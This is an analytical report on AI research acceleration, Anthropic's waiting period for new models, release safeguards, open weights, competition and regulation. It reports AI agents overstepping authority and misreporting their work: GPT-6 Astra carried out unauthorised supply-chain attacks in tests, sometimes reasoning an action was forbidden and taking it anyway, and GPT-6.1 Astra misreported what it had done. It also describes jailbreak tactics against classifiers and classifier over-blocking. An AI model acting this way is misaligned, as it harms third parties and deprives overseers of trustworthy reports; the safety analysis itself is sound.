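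The best later evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, using an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

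The estimate varies with the method, from 1.1 to 2.9 across other reasonable analyses of the data. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. METR settled on a doubling but would not be surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3.

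METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and 80 percent of the increase comes from AI, Anthropic would be working at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI.

In informal polls, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence, but even if accurate, they would be compatible with a doubling of the company's overall productivity. If AI did half of a project's work twelve times as fast but could not speed up the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, a 100-day project would take about 54 days, and the company would work about 1.8 times as fast.

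METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, places the industry in a stage where AI does most of the research and people supervise. That goes further than the staff METR interviewed, who described AI mainly as an assistant.

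Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers a roadmap for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is an unusual case in which openness could increase the danger. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

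The change would not have been visible in public models either. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump with Mythos. He thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who reads the findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety framework.

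### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

One doubling of pace does not show that another will follow, because that depends on whether AI speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. Suppose each generation of models makes research 1.5 times as fast, while the next improvement takes 1.2 times as much work. Each generation then takes 80 percent as long as the one before, and progress keeps accelerating. If the next improvement took 1.8 times as much work, each generation would take 20 percent longer and progress would slow, even though the models were still speeding up research.

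METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next twelve months. But it has little confidence in that conclusion and changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

OpenAI is working towards more automation. It says it is making strong progress on a model that could advance research in deep learning and alignment by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. The company also treats self-improvement as a hazard and sets specific thresholds for it in its safety framework. In November it proposed limits on how capable a model may become, whereas Amodei wants to restrict how soon a new model may work on its successor.

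### The waiting period

Anthropic's trial, which Amodei announced on 30 November, works as follows:

1. The company finishes training a model that advances the frontier of capabilities.
2. For the next 14 days, its staff do not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.
3. They may use it for safety and security work during this time. The restriction applies only to the new model, so capability research can continue with older ones.
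4. After 14 days, the new model may join the capability research.

Amodei calls the measure an experiment, and Anthropic may lengthen the wait. He proposes that a future law initially require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend substantially. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

How much a wait slows progress depends on how long each generation takes to produce. Suppose a company needs 120 days per generation and can do no useful work on the next one during the wait. Without a wait, it can produce at most 3.0 generations a year (365 ÷ 120). A 14-day wait lengthens the cycle to 134 days and lowers the maximum to 2.7. A 75-day wait, the middle of Amodei's range, lengthens the cycle to 195 days and lowers the maximum to 1.9.

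The same calculation for faster research gives these yearly maximums:

| Time to produce a generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 4.6 |

A wait therefore matters most if AI research becomes extremely fast. A 75-day wait would allow fewer than five generations a year, however quickly the models worked. A 14-day wait would allow up to 26, far too many for people to study each model properly before it helped build the next.

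Häggström finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He calculates that if humanity were six AI generations from losing control, waiting 14 days at each generation would delay the disaster by only 84 days. On the same assumptions, a legal minimum of 75 days would delay it by 450 days. He would prefer Anthropic to stop altogether.

According to The Straits Times, Amodei defends the short wait by saying that even a limited delay is enough to keep a new model from immediately starting to improve the next generation. A prepared team can run many tests in two weeks, but that may be too short to find a problem that appears only after long use, let alone repair it.

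### Ways around the wait

A company could fit a 14-day wait into its normal schedule by using the time for testing it would have done anyway, and it could continue its capability research with the previous model. Suppose the previous model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and the new one would make it three times as fast. In 14 days with the previous model, the company does work that would have taken about 9.3 days with the new one, so it loses less than 5 days. With a 75-day wait, it would lose 25 days.

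If the new model would instead make research ten times as fast, the 14-day wait sets the company back about 11 days and the 75-day wait 60. The setback is therefore small for a model only slightly better than its predecessor and grows with the improvement, as does people's need for time to study the model. This partly answers the objection, though only the longer wait would make much difference.

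The exemption for safety work is harder to police. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better research assistant, and a security project may produce software that speeds up training. Companies could record the purpose of every research job that uses a new model, much as OpenAI links its jobs to safety cases. Outside evaluators could then check a sample, though they would still have to judge borderline cases.

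Someone must also decide which models have to wait. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company could avoid it by making many small improvements. Suppose the law required a wait for any gain of 5 points or more on a capability index, and each new model gained 3 points. No model would have to wait if each were compared only with its predecessor. A regulator could close this gap by comparing each model with the last one that completed a wait. The second new model would then be 6 points above that baseline and would have to wait. People could still dispute which index to use.

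The rule also needs to define when the wait starts. Anthropic counts from the end of training, but developers save usable copies well before then. If staff could use a nearly finished copy for capability research, a ban on using the final version would achieve little. Covering every saved copy of a model until its wait ended would be stricter and easier to apply.

### Waiting while rivals continue

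On the example's figures, a company that waited 75 days would produce 1.9 generations a year, while a rival that did not wait would produce 3.0. After two years the rival would be more than two generations ahead, and its models would probably pose the greatest danger. This is the best argument for a law requiring the longer wait of every frontier company. Foreign developers outside the law's reach could still gain on the companies that obeyed it.

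Häggström rejects this reasoning. He objects that Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if competitors are guaranteed to do the same, and holds that a company on course to destroy the world should take any available delay unconditionally. His principle is persuasive if one company's delay postpones the disaster, but it may not be if a less careful rival causes it first.

However, competition does not explain why Anthropic chose 14 days. At the same time, the company accepted a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. If it could accept that delay, it could probably also keep a new model out of capability research for longer than two weeks, especially since its staff could continue using the old one.

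## Safeguards at release and the decision to withhold a model

After release, a model's users include strangers who want to misuse it and can try as often as they like. A developer that keeps the weights private can put five safeguards in their way:

1. Training teaches the model to refuse dangerous requests.
2. Classifiers, which are separate and usually smaller AI systems, screen requests and answers.
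3. The company checks who its customers are.
4. It reserves the most dangerous functions for customers it trusts.
5. It closes the accounts of people who misuse the model.

Training alone does little against skilled attackers. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, without classifiers, Claude blocked only 14 percent of a set of advanced jailbreak attempts. Classifiers stop most of the rest, but a patient attacker can spread a project over many conversations that each look innocent. A company can detect this only if it keeps records. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. This is a drawback for confidential work. Banning users also achieves little if they can open new accounts under false names, so bans work best alongside identity checks.

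Of these safeguards, customers mostly notice the classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says the classifiers check every request to Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, along with the files and search results the model reads. A document can therefore trigger them even if the customer typed nothing suspicious. When a cybersecurity request looks risky, an older model, Opus 4.8, may answer it instead.

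### How well classifiers work

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples generated from written rules. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. In automated tests, the first version of the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent to 4.4 percent. It also raised computing costs by 23.7 percent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*.

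Attackers got past this version by breaking a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model answer in code words. Both tricks worked because the system judged requests and answers separately. The disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test fell from 74 percent to 49 percent under one such attack and 32 percent under another. They expect attackers to find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

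The team then tried three new designs. Paid testers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A strategy counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it worked on more than five of the questions, with answers at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Relative computing cost |
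|---|---|---|---|
| Request and answer judged separately | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.019 | 67 |
| Both judged together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.009 | 100 |
| Cheap screening first, then a full check | 5 in 569,000 | 0.009 | 19 |
| Newest version | 1 in 198,000 | 0.005 | under 2.5 |

The newest version needs little extra computation because its first stage reuses calculations the model has already made. A simple program called a probe looks for signs of harmful content in the model's internal activity. It flags about 5.5 percent of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, and a second stage combines the probe's result with that of a separate classifier. The whole system increases computation by about 1 percent. In a month of real traffic, it refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests. At that rate, it would refuse 5,000 out of ten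 million harmless requests, compared with about 38,000 at the first version's rate.

The savings are clear, but the gain in security is less certain. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have turned up three or four high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with roughly a 12 percent chance of finding one or none by luck. The paid testers found no strategy that worked on all eight questions against either of the last two designs, but experts outside the programme found such universal jailbreaks for the earlier of the two, using automated tools and a lot of effort. SecurityWeek reports that outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, but that result deserves the same caution.

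Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to catch as much as possible, and at launch they intervened in just under 5 percent of sessions, according to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the interventions lowered Fable 5's score on the independent science test from 93 to 56 percent, which would put it in 94th place instead of second. A biologist using the model for legitimate work could expect similar interruptions.

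Some of this over-blocking proved avoidable. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports about 85 percent fewer switches to a weaker model on biology questions after Anthropic changed the biology safeguards in August. In cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are harder to tell apart, Anthropic kept a wide margin for the more capable Fable 5.1 and accepted that its classifiers would continue to block some harmless work.

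### Releasing a model to a few customers first

A company can avoid some of this trade-off by giving different customers different versions. Anthropic offered an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to approved organisations. It later released two versions of one underlying model. The public got Fable 5, which has the full safeguards. Mythos 5, which has some of them lifted, replaced Mythos Preview for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers in Project Glasswing, a programme Anthropic runs with the US government.

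Reserving Mythos 5 for partners gives defenders time to find and repair flaws before attackers have an equally capable model. But since Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, a complete jailbreak of Fable 5 would give an outsider much of what Anthropic reserves for its partners. Small organisations that are not partners have to wait for access, although attackers may target them too.

OpenAI has likewise released models first to selected partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Vetting customers reduces misuse but does not stop an agent from overstepping its instructions while working for an honest customer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra for this behaviour before its public release. In simulated cybersecurity work, Astra carried out an unauthorised supply-chain attack, which corrupts software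 that other people rely on, in 29.2 percent of runs. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3 percent, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. The institute had tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. The figures therefore show how much the safeguards have to prevent, rather than how often customers would see such attacks.

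### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September it announced that it would not. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing complex tasks, but in internal tests it was worse in two respects:

- **Honesty about its work.** It did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done.
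- **Staying within its authority.** It pressed on without asking for permission, and sometimes used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe.

The two problems make each other worse, because a user who gets a false account of an agent's work may never learn that the agent exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI itself decided to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised concerns. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". She described a trade-off between keeping an agent within its limits and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. The new version had improved on laziness. Training that rewards persistence may also teach an agent to treat a missing permission as another obstacle to overcome, though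 OpenAI had not yet established the cause. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that the company planned to investigate.

OpenAI kept the base model, which it hoped to train further with reinforcement learning and use to build future GPT-6 models, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* points out that the company did not say whether it would keep testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally. Withholding the model protected customers but did not remove the risks of theft and internal testing.

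The Journal treated the decision as one of the clearest signs so far that misbehaving agents could hold up the industry. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "normal course", saying the model would not have been good for users. Altman's description seems more accurate. Few customers would want an agent that misreports its work, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, so OpenAI lost little by skipping a version. Mowshowitz welcomed the decision partly because he thought models were coming out too fast anyway.

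Ordinary quality control can still prevent serious harm, and it matters that OpenAI counted these faults as reasons to stop. Withholding a model that customers would have liked, because of the danger to other people, would be stronger evidence of the company's caution.

### Anthropic's pause in general releases

In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its classifiers against misuse. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause had delayed some launches, and Amodei called the delays costly.

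The release pause keeps finished models from the public and is separate from the delay in pretraining, though Johnson's article conflates the two. Neither takes existing products off the market. Anthropic had kept releasing models in the preceding months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

According to Amodei, the problem in this case was with the safeguards, not the product. Customers might have been happy with the new models, and the people at risk were mostly outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack. This makes the pause better evidence of unusual caution than OpenAI's decision. Still, it may have hurt Anthropic less than it would have hurt a company that was behind. In September, Mowshowitz had judged that Anthropic had a clear lead and suggested that it release no new top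 models until about the end of the year unless a rival caught up.

The pause is also a reason to treat the good test results for classifiers with caution. Cunningham and colleagues measured how well their system blocked questions about weapons, but they used models that Anthropic has since surpassed. A classifier that is good enough for those models may miss too much when a single successful jailbreak gives the attacker a far more capable assistant.

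### When the weights are public

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of these safeguards. Users run the model on their own machines, where they can switch off any classifier and train away the refusals, and the developer has no account to close. Publication also cannot be reversed, just as the leak of LLaMA could not. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but it still circulates widely.

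Testing before release therefore matters more for open models than for closed ones. Transformer criticises the Chinese company DeepSeek for publishing the weights of its v3.2 model in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. DeepSeek may have run tests without publishing the results. Transformer concedes that the model was probably not capable enough to be dangerous, and that there were few concrete cases of anyone using DeepSeek's models to cause serious harm.

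There are still strong reasons to publish weights. Outsiders can study an open model directly, whereas Fable 5's safeguards prevented independent testers from measuring what the model itself could do. Safety researchers need the weights to find out whether a protection survives retraining. A hospital can use an open model to search its own software for flaws without applying to a partner programme, sending confidential code to another company or being blocked by an overcautious classifier. No supplier can later withdraw the model or change its behaviour. Open weights also keep a handful of companies from deciding who may use the most powerful systems, a power that they or their governments could abuse.

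These benefits clearly outweigh the risks for most models, which could not do great harm even without safeguards. The balance is closer in cybersecurity, where defenders can use the same model to fix the flaws that attackers would exploit. It is worst for biological weapons, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing software. A developer should therefore decide whether to release a model's weights based on what the model can do after someone has removed its refusals and retrained it, even if the published version behaves well.

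How much time a company gains by withholding a model depends on how far open models lag behind. Mathur reports Amodei's estimate that Chinese models lag by six to twelve months, but this is only a rough guide to open models because the two groups only partly overlap. If open models lagged by the same amount, one as capable as Fable 5, released in June 2026, would be freely available between December 2026 and June 2027. Glasswing's partners would have until then to repair the flaws such a model can find.

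Transformer warns that American companies will use the prospect of dangerous models existing anyway as an excuse to cut corners, arguing that one more makes little difference. But a six-month delay can be enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software. It is less useful against dangers that take longer to defend against.

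## Competition, outside checks and common rules

When a company withholds a model or delays a training run, it alone bears the loss, while its competitors and the public share the benefit. It may therefore reject a precaution that would be worthwhile for everyone as a whole. Whether it does depends on how far the precaution would set it back and on what its rivals do.

### Why one careful company may not be enough

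Take two companies, A and B, that compete for revenue worth 100. They split it equally if both work at the same pace, but a company that takes precautions alone gets only 25. A catastrophe would cost each of them 500. Its probability is 10 percent if both hurry, 6 percent if one of them is careful and 2 percent if both are. Subtracting the expected loss from the revenue gives these invented pay-offs:

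| | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 40, B gets 40 | A gets −5, B gets 45 |
| **A hurries** | A gets 45, B gets −5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B hurries, A can lower its expected loss by 20, from 50 to 30, by being careful, but it gives up 25 in revenue. If B is careful, A can gain 25 in revenue by hurrying and adds only 20 to its expected loss. Both companies therefore hurry and end up with nothing, although each would have had 40 if both had been careful. A's precautions would also have saved B 20 and protected people outside both companies, but A earns nothing from that.

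A's best choice depends heavily on how much the precaution costs. If A lost only 15 in revenue by being careful when B was not, A would do better to be careful whatever B did.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a harsher contest, in which the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything and only the winner's precautions count. A careful team that loses has not reduced the risk at all. The model has four parts:

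1. Each of *n* teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and a maximum μ, assigned at random.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* from 0, where disaster is certain if it wins, to 1, where disaster is impossible.
3. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.
4. A team scores 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins without one. The letter *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

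If the teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each does best to choose a safety level of *s* = μ/(*ne*), up to the maximum of 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 1/2, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent. A third team raises it to 67 percent. With two teams and half the enmity, the risk falls to zero.

If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*, again up to 1. When *e* is 1, the team behind would give up all safety to win, so the leader can take only as many precautions as its lead allows. The average lead between two such teams is 1/3, so the average risk is 67 percent, compared with 50 percent when the teams don't know one another's capabilities. The risk is higher because a team that knows its lead is narrow cuts precautions to stay ahead.

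The model leaves out some reasons for hope. Its teams race only once, cannot make agreements and never learn from a minor accident. Real companies release several AI models a year, so a company can be careful for as long as its rivals are, if it can check that they are.

### What the companies did in 2026

The companies' written policies fit the pay-off table. Anthropic's February 2026 framework dropped the company's pledge to pause alone when its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework already allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

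Conditional promises can help companies cooperate if each promises to stop when the others stop. These clauses mostly allow a company to do less on safety when a rival is careless instead, without firmly promising anything in return if a rival becomes more careful.

Google kept releasing models through the autumn. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Amodei's November essay, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, when Gemini 4 Neon came out. Neon was not a response to Anthropic's delay, which Amodei announced later. Anthropic had also released new versions of Fable and Mythos on 9 November. On 29 November, the day before Amodei asked Congress to limit self-improvement, Google DeepMind credited it for Gemini's leap, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026).

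Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed down that year without any guarantee that others would. One explanation is that the pauses, which lasted between 11 days and about six weeks, were short enough to be worthwhile whatever rivals did. OpenAI had also just learned how damaging carelessness could be. The pauses are good evidence that a leading company can accept a delay of some weeks without serious harm to its position, but no company has yet chosen to fall several months behind.

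### The race to the top

Amodei believes that one company's restraint can lead others to follow. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and competitors adopt it to attract staff, customers and good publicity. Many recruits have told Anthropic that they joined because of such a practice. Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do so.

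He acknowledges that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies this strategy overall, though he concedes that the company has made many mistakes.

Mowshowitz likes the recruiting story but doubts that the strategy is a good trade. He thinks Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to the top, and he considers even Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. If he is right, the strategy speeds up the arrival of dangerous systems, and the precautions it encourages will not be enough. He adds that Anthropic could set an example from second place. Amodei agrees, but says it would have less influence there. Candidates may also praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much recruits value that practice.

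The two companies made a promise in September that supports both men's positions. On the 12th, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. This is how the race to the top is supposed to work. However, competitors can copy an announcement much more easily than a practice, and what followed was less impressive.

### Embedded evaluators

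An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with lasting access to a developer, close to that of an employee. Ordinary testers see only how a nearly finished model behaves, while an embedded team can also look at how the company trained it, which alarms staff ignored and whether managers kept their promises. In September, Amodei said checking those promises was part of the evaluators' job and called their access the key to verifying any agreement on pacing. Without embedded evaluators, a company that slowed down would have to take its rivals' word that they had slowed down too.

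By mid-October, six METR employees had office space and computers at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They could not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

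Other evaluators get less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in that tier need Anthropic's approval to publish.

Banks are the precedent for this arrangement, but the resemblance is limited. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who follow a procedure shaped by decades of experience. He expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so that their findings cover only what they manage to reach. Bank examiners also work for the government, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI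 choose their own evaluators.

OpenAI announced its first four assessors on 16 November:

- **Apollo Research** is looking for signs that models covertly work against their developer. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives the size of its team as six and the duration as four months.
- **METR** is assessing misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures the company's own tests may have missed.
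- **Transluce** is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models and will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors receive the saved copies of models, training data, source code and monitoring records that each assessment needs. This is far more than outsiders could see a year earlier, but it falls short of Altman's promise. None of the assessors can read the internal Slack messages in which employees discuss problems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). When contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, Apollo's team must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group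 Nightingale, says staff interviews are important because employees point out what outsiders have missed.

Apollo may publish something it learned from an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz notes that if OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI may not demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These terms are valuable because they at least let readers see where evidence is missing.

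His most serious criticism is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. A competitor deciding whether to trust OpenAI's restraint would care most about that. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed see the programme as a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

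Both companies limit access partly to protect trade secrets. A regulator could hold the sensitive details and publish only its conclusion, as bank supervisors do. Private evaluators have to negotiate with the company they are assessing for every such detail.

### Common measures and a standards body

To agree on a pace, companies also need a common measure of progress, since neither computing power nor perplexity is reliable enough alone. Armstrong and colleagues' result suggests some caution about publishing companies' scores on such a measure. A company that learns it leads by only a few weeks may decide not to pause for fear of losing its lead. Publishing the scores is more likely to help if the companies have already agreed on what each must do at a given level, and if an evaluator can check that each has done it.

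Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation that might set such rules, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the companies were working on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that they first wanted federal oversight. According to unnamed sources in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, the companies then decided to go ahead without it and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

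Their model is FINRA, the private organisation that supervises American stockbrokers. FINRA can fine brokers and expel them, and expulsion is a serious penalty because the law requires most firms that deal with the public to belong to it. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. Without such a law, an AI authority could publish good standards and embarrass a member that broke them, but it could not stop the member from leaving and training any AI system it liked.

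Competition law is a further obstacle because it generally bars rivals from agreeing to restrict what they produce, and a pact to improve their products more slowly could look like such an agreement. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

### Rules that already apply

Several rules cover frontier developers already. Most of them require companies to assess and disclose risks.

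| Rule | Force | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law, with fines | Covers risks from development if the company markets the model in the EU | Largely outside the law if the company never markets the model | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Law, with fines | Only through the company's own published framework | Yes, through risk summaries sent to the state | Yes, through a published report |
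| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Law | Disclosure, with no approval of runs | Disclosure, with no approval of use | Disclosure |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Possible, through outside assessment of safety controls | Possible, in the same way | Possible, in the same way |

The European rules are the strictest on the list. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, which may be before training ends. It must then test the model, reduce its risks, secure it and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market but does not license training runs.

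California's law covers more of what happens inside the company. A large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments. New York largely copied this approach. Amodei describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as transparency legislation, meant to let the public see what companies do before lawmakers decide what to forbid.

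Six companies signed the White House Accord on 29 September. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI presents its new assessments as part of its commitment under the Accord to independent checks of its safety controls. Those assessments cover training and internal use, so the voluntary promise has had some effect, but a company that ignored the Accord would face no legal penalty.

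Courts are another outside check. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. The court has yet to test these allegations. The prospect of damages gives a company a reason to be careful even where no specific rule applies. It would also change the pay-off table, because a careless company would pay for more of the harm. Damages cannot have this effect if a disaster is so large that the company could never pay, or if it leaves nobody to sue.

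### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's position

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that transparency, which he had recently called for, was no longer enough. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass inspection before they carry passengers, and wanted the government to be able to block a model's release based on outside tests. He thought harsher measures might become necessary if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, but did not yet want them.

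In November he asked for a law that would also reach into development. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out its five principles:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company would assess alignment, monitoring and security each time it started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
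3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors.
5. **Pacing.** A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and the safety requirements for each. It could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards, even if the model posed no immediate danger.

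The fifth principle would change the incentives most. It would let a regulator act when a company had not met the requirements for a model as capable as its own, whereas the second requires the regulator to find an unacceptable risk first. Amodei prefers this approach to a cap on computing power, but he has proposed no thresholds, so nobody can yet judge how strict the law would be.

Amodei also wants state laws and ordinary liability to remain in force. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its legislative proposal, accepted that a federal law might override state rules on the specific safety functions it covered. By November, Amodei wanted any federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

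Mowshowitz worries more about enforcement. A reluctant company could comply with a duty to report risks in form only. A duty to test also adds little unless a bad result has consequences, because the major developers already test their models. The power to block that Amodei proposes would create those consequences if regulators had the expertise and courage to use it.

OpenAI's position has shifted more than once. In 2023 Altman asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The limits he proposed with Greg Brockman in November 2026 are closer to his first position, but the proposal does not specify who would judge whether a developer's safeguards were sufficient. The limits would amount to a licence if a government made that judgment, and to a shared standard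 if the companies made it themselves.

### Whether the rules would protect the leaders

Some critics think Amodei wants regulation because it would help Anthropic. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a partisan column, accuses him of trying to protect established American companies from competition. It reports that Anthropic had just sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that only firms with large legal teams could comply, so the incumbents would write the rules and shut out everyone else.

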